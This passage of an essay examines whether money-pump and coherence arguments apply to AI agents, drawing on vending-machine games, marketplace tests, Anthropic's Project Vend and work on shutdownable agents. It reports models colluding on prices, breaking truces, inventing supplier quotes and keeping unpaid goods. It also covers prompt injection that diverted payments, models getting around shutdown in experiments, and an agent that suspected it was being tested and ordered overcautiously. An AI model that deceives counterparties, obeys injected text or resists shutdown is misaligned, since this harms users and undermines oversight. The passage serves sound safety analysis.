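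Competition limited how much even a skilled negotiator could take. One program, which had learned by bargaining with a single opponent at a time, won a shipment as a carrier 62% of the time when there were equal numbers of shippers and carriers. That fell to 16% when shippers were scarce, because a shipper could accept a cheaper offer from another carrier. Competition similarly protects the naive consumer in Laibson and Yariv's theorem.

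### Deceit among vending machines

In the arena games run by the testing company Andon Labs, several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and try to make the most money, which gives them the motive that Bales's exploiter needs. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in which every agent could buy drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree not to charge less than $2.15. It then undercut them at $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

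TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its games, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi. Opus 5 also made up quotes from competing suppliers to get lower prices. Futurism reports that in another set of games, Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three newer models didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

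AI agents will evidently take advantage of others when instructed to make money. They do it by lying and by using their market position, which is how Bales thinks people mostly do it. Opus 5 lost its water sales because it believed Sol's promise, and an expected-utility maximizer that trusted Sol would have lost them too.

Trading badly didn't ruin any of the models either. When models ran a vending machine alone, starting with $500, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* presents this as a test of whether models can "stay coherent". Coherence here means managing a business sensibly for a year, and a model with a few preference cycles might do that quite well.

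*Magentic Marketplace* also tested deliberate manipulation. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, inserting text that posed as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. More coherent preferences wouldn't have helped these agents, because their mistake was to treat text in a business's description as instructions.

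### Has anyone tried a real money pump?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that finds a preference cycle in an AI agent, gives the agent money and then trades with it until it pays to go around the cycle. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closest. It describes a problem involving several resources to a language model and has the model choose between every pair of them. If the choices form a cycle, the model is asked whether it wants to change its preferences to remove the cycle. The paper focuses on cycles because they allow very simple money pumps, but it doesn't run one. Its results show whether a model objects to a cycle when someone points it out, but not whether the model would pay to go around one.

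A real test wouldn't be hard to build. The hotel-booking agent from the previous section valued two rooms at $300 and $360 but would pay $100 to swap the cheaper one for the better one. Researchers could look for a mismatch like this in an actual agent, predict the loss ($40 in this example), then give the agent a budget and make the offers. They could run one version in which the agent has a record of its earlier trades and another in which each offer goes to a fresh copy. If only the copies lost money, memory would be protecting the agent, even though its prices were just as inconsistent. The researchers would also need to make some agents ordinary bad offers, to check that exploiting the mismatch loses them more money than carelessness alone would.

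Until someone does this, the direct evidence for premise 2 has to come from elsewhere.

### Prices that don't add up to a dollar

Automated traders already profit from inconsistent prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a share in each pays $1 if that candidate does. If the shares cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, anyone who buys one of each spends 95 cents and is certain to get $1 back. Prices in related markets can be inconsistent too. Suppose a share in a candidate's victory costs 45 cents in one market, and a share in her party's defeat costs 50 cents in another. Buying both also guarantees $1 for 95 cents, as long as the party can't win without her.

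*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, made about $40 million in profit from the two kinds of gap combined.

This is better evidence for premise 2 than the bargaining experiments, because the profit came from the inconsistency itself. But the inconsistency was in the market's prices, and it could have arisen even if each trader's beliefs were perfectly coherent. One person may have sold shares in the first candidate too cheaply, and someone else shares in the second. The gaps were also unusually easy to exploit, because the prices were public, the shares were interchangeable, and a program could add up the prices instantly. An agent's preferences between hotel rooms are normally private, but they would be nearly as exposed if the agent published standing offers to swap one room for another,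 since anyone could look for a cycle in the offers.

Arbitrage also tends to correct the prices. Buying all three candidates' shares pushes their total price up towards a dollar, until no profit remains. But the fruit agent's preferences stay the same after each round, so a trader can repeat the same trades.

### Speed, probing and copies

AI agents could trade with each other faster than humans do, which would help an exploiter. If a trader took the fruit agent around its three-cent cycle once a second, a $100 budget like those in Project Deal would last less than an hour. However, agents that bargain in ordinary language use computing power for every message. If each swap cost the trader a cent to negotiate, the whole cycle would earn nothing. An agent that loses only a few cents per cycle is therefore more exposed where it trades through standard offers that a simple program can accept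 than where it has to negotiate each swap.

Someone who wants to exploit an AI agent can also often practice first, by paying for access to the same model and questioning it thousands of times in private, as researchers do. A human salesperson has to learn a customer's weaknesses by dealing with that customer, who may get suspicious after repeated strange offers.

Practice against the agent itself may work too. In a simulated trading world of six countries, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, compared agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. One of them kept notes on its opponents and on how its past deals had turned out. Over 20 games against an opponent that never learned, its score for economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2. An otherwise identical agent that forgot everything between games reached only 65.2. Both sides can gain in this game, so the improvement needn't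 have come at the opponent's expense. (Much of the skill lies in avoiding useless agreements. Agents without these extra tools reached agreement 75% of the time and still scored only 57.1 on average, partly because some deals were invalid or promised goods that never fully arrived.)

The most important difference may be that many agents are copies of one model. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a preference cycle in a model, and exploiting the cycle earns a dollar a year from each agent that has it. The search would take 10,000 years to pay for itself with one agent, but less than four days with a million. Each owner would lose a dollar a year, which almost nobody would look into.

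Premise 2 would then be true of these agents, but premise 3 would be false of each of them. When victims are all different, the fact that each would lose only a tiny share of its resources suggests that nobody will bother to exploit them. But the gain from exploiting copies depends on how many there are, so exploiting them can be profitable even if each loses a negligible amount.

A single prompt injection can already exploit many agents, because the same paragraph in a restaurant's description can affect every customer whose agent runs a vulnerable model. Conflicting preferences may vary more between agents, since agents act for people with different tastes. A preference cycle that comes from one user's muddled instructions won't appear in anyone else's agent, but a habit of the model itself, such as favoring whichever option comes first, is much more likely to be common to all its copies.

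### Cheap defenses

An agent can block many money pumps without changing its preferences. Suppose the fruit agent records its trades, shares the record with any copies of itself, and refuses to buy back anything it has given up that day. It then pays for two swaps and turns down the third, so it loses at most two cents a day, however many traders approach it and whatever names they use. The rule will sometimes block a sensible purchase, such as rebooking a room that a traveler canceled but now needs, but the agent could ask its owner to approve exceptions.

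This rule doesn't catch everything. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays a cent to keep the apple it already has, so it never buys anything back. It would need another rule against paying people to stop making offers. The hotel agent buys one room, swaps it for another and sells that one, so it never gets the same room twice. It could compare its final position with its starting one, but it would notice the problem only after spending $400 on a room that it values at $360. It does better to check its own prices before it trades. Its prices for the two rooms differ by $60, so it should refuse to pay more than $60 to swap them. This check takes one subtraction, but it also makes the agent slightly more coherent.

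Limits work best when ordinary software enforces them. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to stay within their budgets, but some overspent. In the freight market, the software rejected any carrier's offer more than 7.5% below the route's normal price, so on a $2,000 route a carrier could lose no more than $150, however badly it bargained. Capping an agent's payments for swapping fruit at a dollar a day would similarly stop the three-cent cycle after 33 rounds each day, even if the agent's preferences remained circular.

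Price limits on single deals are a weaker defense against money pumps, because each trade in a pump can be reasonably priced. Too much caution also costs money. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran a vending machine for a simulated year and suspected throughout that failed suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It was partly right, since the test's description warns that suppliers may cheat or go out of business. But it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and it came 12th.

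## When selection would reach an AI system's preferences

Spending caps and price checks protect an agent's money without changing its preferences. Premise 4 holds only if something changes the preferences themselves or replaces the systems that have them. Bankruptcy, owners and rivals can do this to firms, and cash reserves delay it. AI systems have rough equivalents of all four.

Training updates select among a model's habits roughly as bankruptcy selects among firms. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and after each batch the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers resemble a firm's owners, since they decide which models to keep improving and which to retire. Rival developers add competition, because customers can switch to their models. An agent's own budget is comparable to a firm's reserves.

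Whether any of these affects a preference cycle depends on whether the loss it causes is visible, stands out from ordinary variation, and falls on someone who can change the system.

| What might act on a cycle | Is the cost visible? | Does it stand out? | Does it fall on someone who can change the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | Only if it lowers the score | Even a small cost can, over enough attempts | Yes, each update changes the model directly |
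| Developers choosing models | Only if tests or complaints reveal it | Only if it is large beside the models' other differences | Yes, if the developer pays for the mistakes or loses sales |
| Customers switching | Only if they check what else the agent could have got | Rarely, if it is a few cents | No, customers can only complain or leave |
| An agent's own budget | Yes, but mixed with its other losses | When the money starts to run out | Rarely, since most agents can't retrain themselves |

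Small costs are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a shopkeeping agent, only one of which has a preference cycle, and profit varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of $3,000. If the cycle costs $3,000 a run, the developer needs about eight runs of each version for the difference in average profit to be twice its standard error. If the cycle costs $30 a run, the developer needs about 80,000 runs of each.

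### A shop that lost its owner's money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. The model, which they called Claudius, chose what to sell, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic.

Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and its biggest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

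This resembles the chair maker's reversals, but conflicting preferences may not be the cause. Anthropic reports that Claudius had trouble with memory, so it may have lost track of its policy. The company also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that wants to please customers as well as make money can give discounts without contradicting itself. But wanting to please customers doesn't explain why, when one offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Selling the drinks would have pleased the customer and made up to $85.

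Anthropic could see the losses, bore them itself, and could change the model. It suggested that reinforcement learning might eventually produce better shopkeepers, but it didn't retrain Claude for the job. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched to newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

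Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. For the same reason, competition between copies of one model might not correct its habits.

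By the end of the second phase, the business rarely had a loss-making week. This may be partly because the staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. Claudius was also still easy to fool. During a vote on what to call the new boss, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one name. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the chief executive, a mistake that more coherent preferences wouldn't have prevented.

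Anthropic kept a money-losing shop open to learn from the agent's mistakes. An ordinary owner would have less patience but might still tolerate some waste. Anthropic points out that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect if it can compete with a human at a lower cost. Suppose a human manager costs $4,000 a month, while an agent costs $500 and wastes another $1,000 through inconsistent decisions. The owner still saves $2,500 a month by using the agent, so its low price gives it some slack to be inconsistent.

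### Agents with their own money and developers with rivals

An agent that trades its own funds has no owner to cover its losses. If its money runs out, it has to stop, but the model it ran on stays the same and other agents go on using it. The developer may never hear about the failure. The agent has the most reason to fix its preferences, but it usually can't retrain the model. It can only write itself a rule or switch to another model.

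Wealth would also shift between such agents too slowly to matter. Suppose one group runs on a model with a preference cycle that costs them 2% of their wealth a year, and an equally rich group runs on an otherwise identical model without the cycle. After ten years, the first group will still have 45% of their combined wealth. Developers will probably have replaced both models long before then, since Project Vend used three versions of Claude in 2025. Whether the next model has the cycle depends mostly on how its developer trains it.

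A developer with rivals has some reason to remove the cycle, because customers who lose money may leave. But customers have to notice the loss, and the staff in Project Deal don't seem to have noticed theirs. Customers also need a better model to switch to. By Winter's reasoning, selection can't favor coherent models if every developer's models have the same inconsistency, which could happen if developers use similar data and methods.

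Investors can weaken the pressure further. If they expect large profits later, they may cover a developer's losses for years, and once they have spent a lot they may do better to spend more, as a bank may with a half-finished project. Users, rather than the developer, also normally pay for the bad trades its models make, unless the developer compensates them or runs the business itself, as Anthropic did in Project Vend.

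A dominant AI with incoherent preferences would fail to get some of the things it wanted, and it might be the only one able to fix the problem. With no rivals to learn from, it could give copies of itself different decision rules and compare how they did in simulations. But it would have to judge the results by its existing preferences, which might conflict about which result was best. Bales also thinks it is unclear whether advanced AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation. A dominant AI might keep whatever incoherence it had when its developers last trained it.

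### What training can remove

Markets reward or punish whole firms, so a bad habit can spread along with a good delivery network. Training can weaken one habit and leave most of the system alone. It makes so many adjustments that even very small effects can add up, and nobody has to notice a bad choice as long as it lowers the score. Suppose each update lowers the odds of such a choice by 0.1%. After 5,000 updates, odds that started out even will have fallen to about 1 to 150. Firms that lose 0.1% of their capital a year, by contrast, take almost 700 years to halve in size relative to their rivals.

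Bales expects people to work hard to make AI systems more capable by improving training methods, keeping the systems that do best, and using AI to help, for example by generating training data. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this work should also make systems less exploitable.

Training only removes incoherence that affects the score. If an agent practices only with honest customers who each buy one thing, a preference cycle never loses it money, so training doesn't select against the cycle. A single score for a long task also doesn't separate good choices from bad ones. An agent that makes $9,000 in a simulated year and loses $30 to a cycle will score well, and the next update may reinforce everything it did, including the cycle. Training can also create habits that lose money. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training had rewarded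 it for being helpful.

Coherence that an AI system learns in one situation may carry over to others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a mathematical model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which training puts no limits on what an agent will want in situations it hasn't met. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would then be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Thorstad finds this implausible because today's AI systems learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases. An agent that learned to price hotel rooms consistently might therefore do the same with flights. But in the tests by Ford and colleagues, AI models' prices were several times less consistent for hotels than for flights, which suggests that coherence may not always carry over.

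### Where the pressure is strongest

Training helps explain Bales's weaker conclusion that pressure towards coherence will be strongest in situations an AI system often meets or where someone is likely to exploit it. He suggests that a system might approximately maximize expected utility in situations similar to those in its training, rather than in all possible situations.

For example, if the hotel-booking agent books millions of rooms and hotels start charging $100 for a swap worth $60 by its own prices, its users will overpay by $40 each time. They will probably complain, and the developer can add such offers to the agent's training. The same agent's preferences about rare minerals might be just as inconsistent and stay that way, because nobody trades minerals with it.

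Bales suggests that, in a world of humans, AI systems might become immune only to the kinds of exploitation humans are capable of. AI traders could find inconsistencies that no human would, which would give developers a reason to remove those too.

### Preferences that allow shutdown

Some violations of the axioms may be worth keeping. Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that don't resist being turned off. In comments on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as EJT, he explains that earlier researchers failed to design such an agent because they considered only agents with complete preferences, thinking that coherence arguments ruled out any others. But a useful agent with complete preferences will often prefer either staying on or shutting down, and may act to bring about the one it prefers.

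Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. Such an agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, which in Thornley's usage means it picks at random. It still has no preference if one of the two gets much better.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or it can resist at the cost of one paperclip:

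| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it does. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences is what he calls neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to change when it shuts down.

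Money pumps that use preferential gaps give the agent no reason to change, because it can avoid them by sticking to a plan. However, Thornley acknowledges that his agent also violates the independence axiom. For example, suppose it earns money for its user and has to choose between two lotteries:

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | $1 (80% chance) | $6 (20% chance) |
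| Lottery Y | $1 (20% chance) | $5 (80% chance) |

The agent prefers X because X pays as much as Y if shutdown comes early and more if it comes late. Suppose the agent gets its lottery only if a coin lands heads, and on tails it earns $1 and shuts down late. If shutdown comes late, the agent then earns an average of $1.83 with X and $2.78 with Y, so before the toss it prefers Y. If the coin lands heads, it prefers X again. A trader could exploit this much as he exploited the Allais ticket holder, by charging the agent a fee not to offer the swap.

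Thornley replies that an agent would probably need a lot of effort and resources to modify its own preferences, and that people can make it harder still. He also expects a neutral agent to use whichever method takes the fewest resources, which would probably be easy for people to spot. This addresses the risk that the agent will change its own preferences, but developers could still change them.

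Tests of the idea are at an early stage. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. used it to train simple agents that move around a grid, which learned to pursue their goals effectively while choosing randomly between lengths. Researchers have since tried the method on four small language models, with more limited success. In one test, the models could accept lower-quality work in return for a better chance of a late shutdown. After this training, they did so in 66% to 93% of answers, 5 to 20 percentage points less often than after ordinary training.

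### Would competition wear these preferences away?

A neutral agent may perform worse than its competitors. Thorstad describes games in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 9, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 9, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5. Both get the maximum usefulness score in these tests, because the score compares an agent's coins only with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make the neutral agent's loss as large as you like.

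Outside such games, Thornley expects that almost any action will leave some chance of both early and late shutdown. The agent would then have complete preferences over its actual options and wouldn't need to choose at random, but it would ignore how its actions affect the time of its shutdown. This can also cost its user money. In one of his examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Its chance of staying on long enough to earn another $100 is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns an extra dollar no matter when shutdown comes, so its user gets an average of $3 instead of $100.

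A loss that large would be easy to see, and users would complain to a developer who could fix it. Selection is therefore much more likely to act on this trait than on a preference cycle that loses three cents. Thornley's solution is to shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, while keeping it neutral about shutdown. But a developer who is losing customers might find it easier to remove the neutrality.

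*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives a reason to think that developers can deliberately keep a disadvantageous trait. Barrington wants AI systems to refuse certain acts, such as killing, however much good those acts would do. Such a system doesn't maximize expected value, and it violates a principle equivalent to independence. But training can reward the refusal. For example, a medical AI would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survived and felt better. Because breaking the rule lowers the system's reward, training doesn't push the system to drop it. Developers could also build the system in two parts, with one proposing actions and the other vetoing those that are too risky.

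Barrington's argument works as long as the developer keeps the same reward. Competition can still push the developer to change it, because customers may prefer a rival's agents that earn more without the rule. But developers keep some traits that cost money in particular uses. For example, Claude's helpfulness made it a poor shopkeeper, but Anthropic didn't train that helpfulness out. Customers may also pay extra for an agent they can reliably turn off. And if a law required every developer's agents to have this trait, none could gain an advantage by dropping it.

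Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad considers the evidence for such resistance weak. In one experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

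Nothing serious was at stake in these tests, so they can't show how a model would behave if shutdown threatened something it strongly wanted. If clear instructions also work in that case, developers have little reason to give up performance for neutrality. If the instructions fail, a developer with plenty of money can accept that loss more easily than one struggling to keep its customers.
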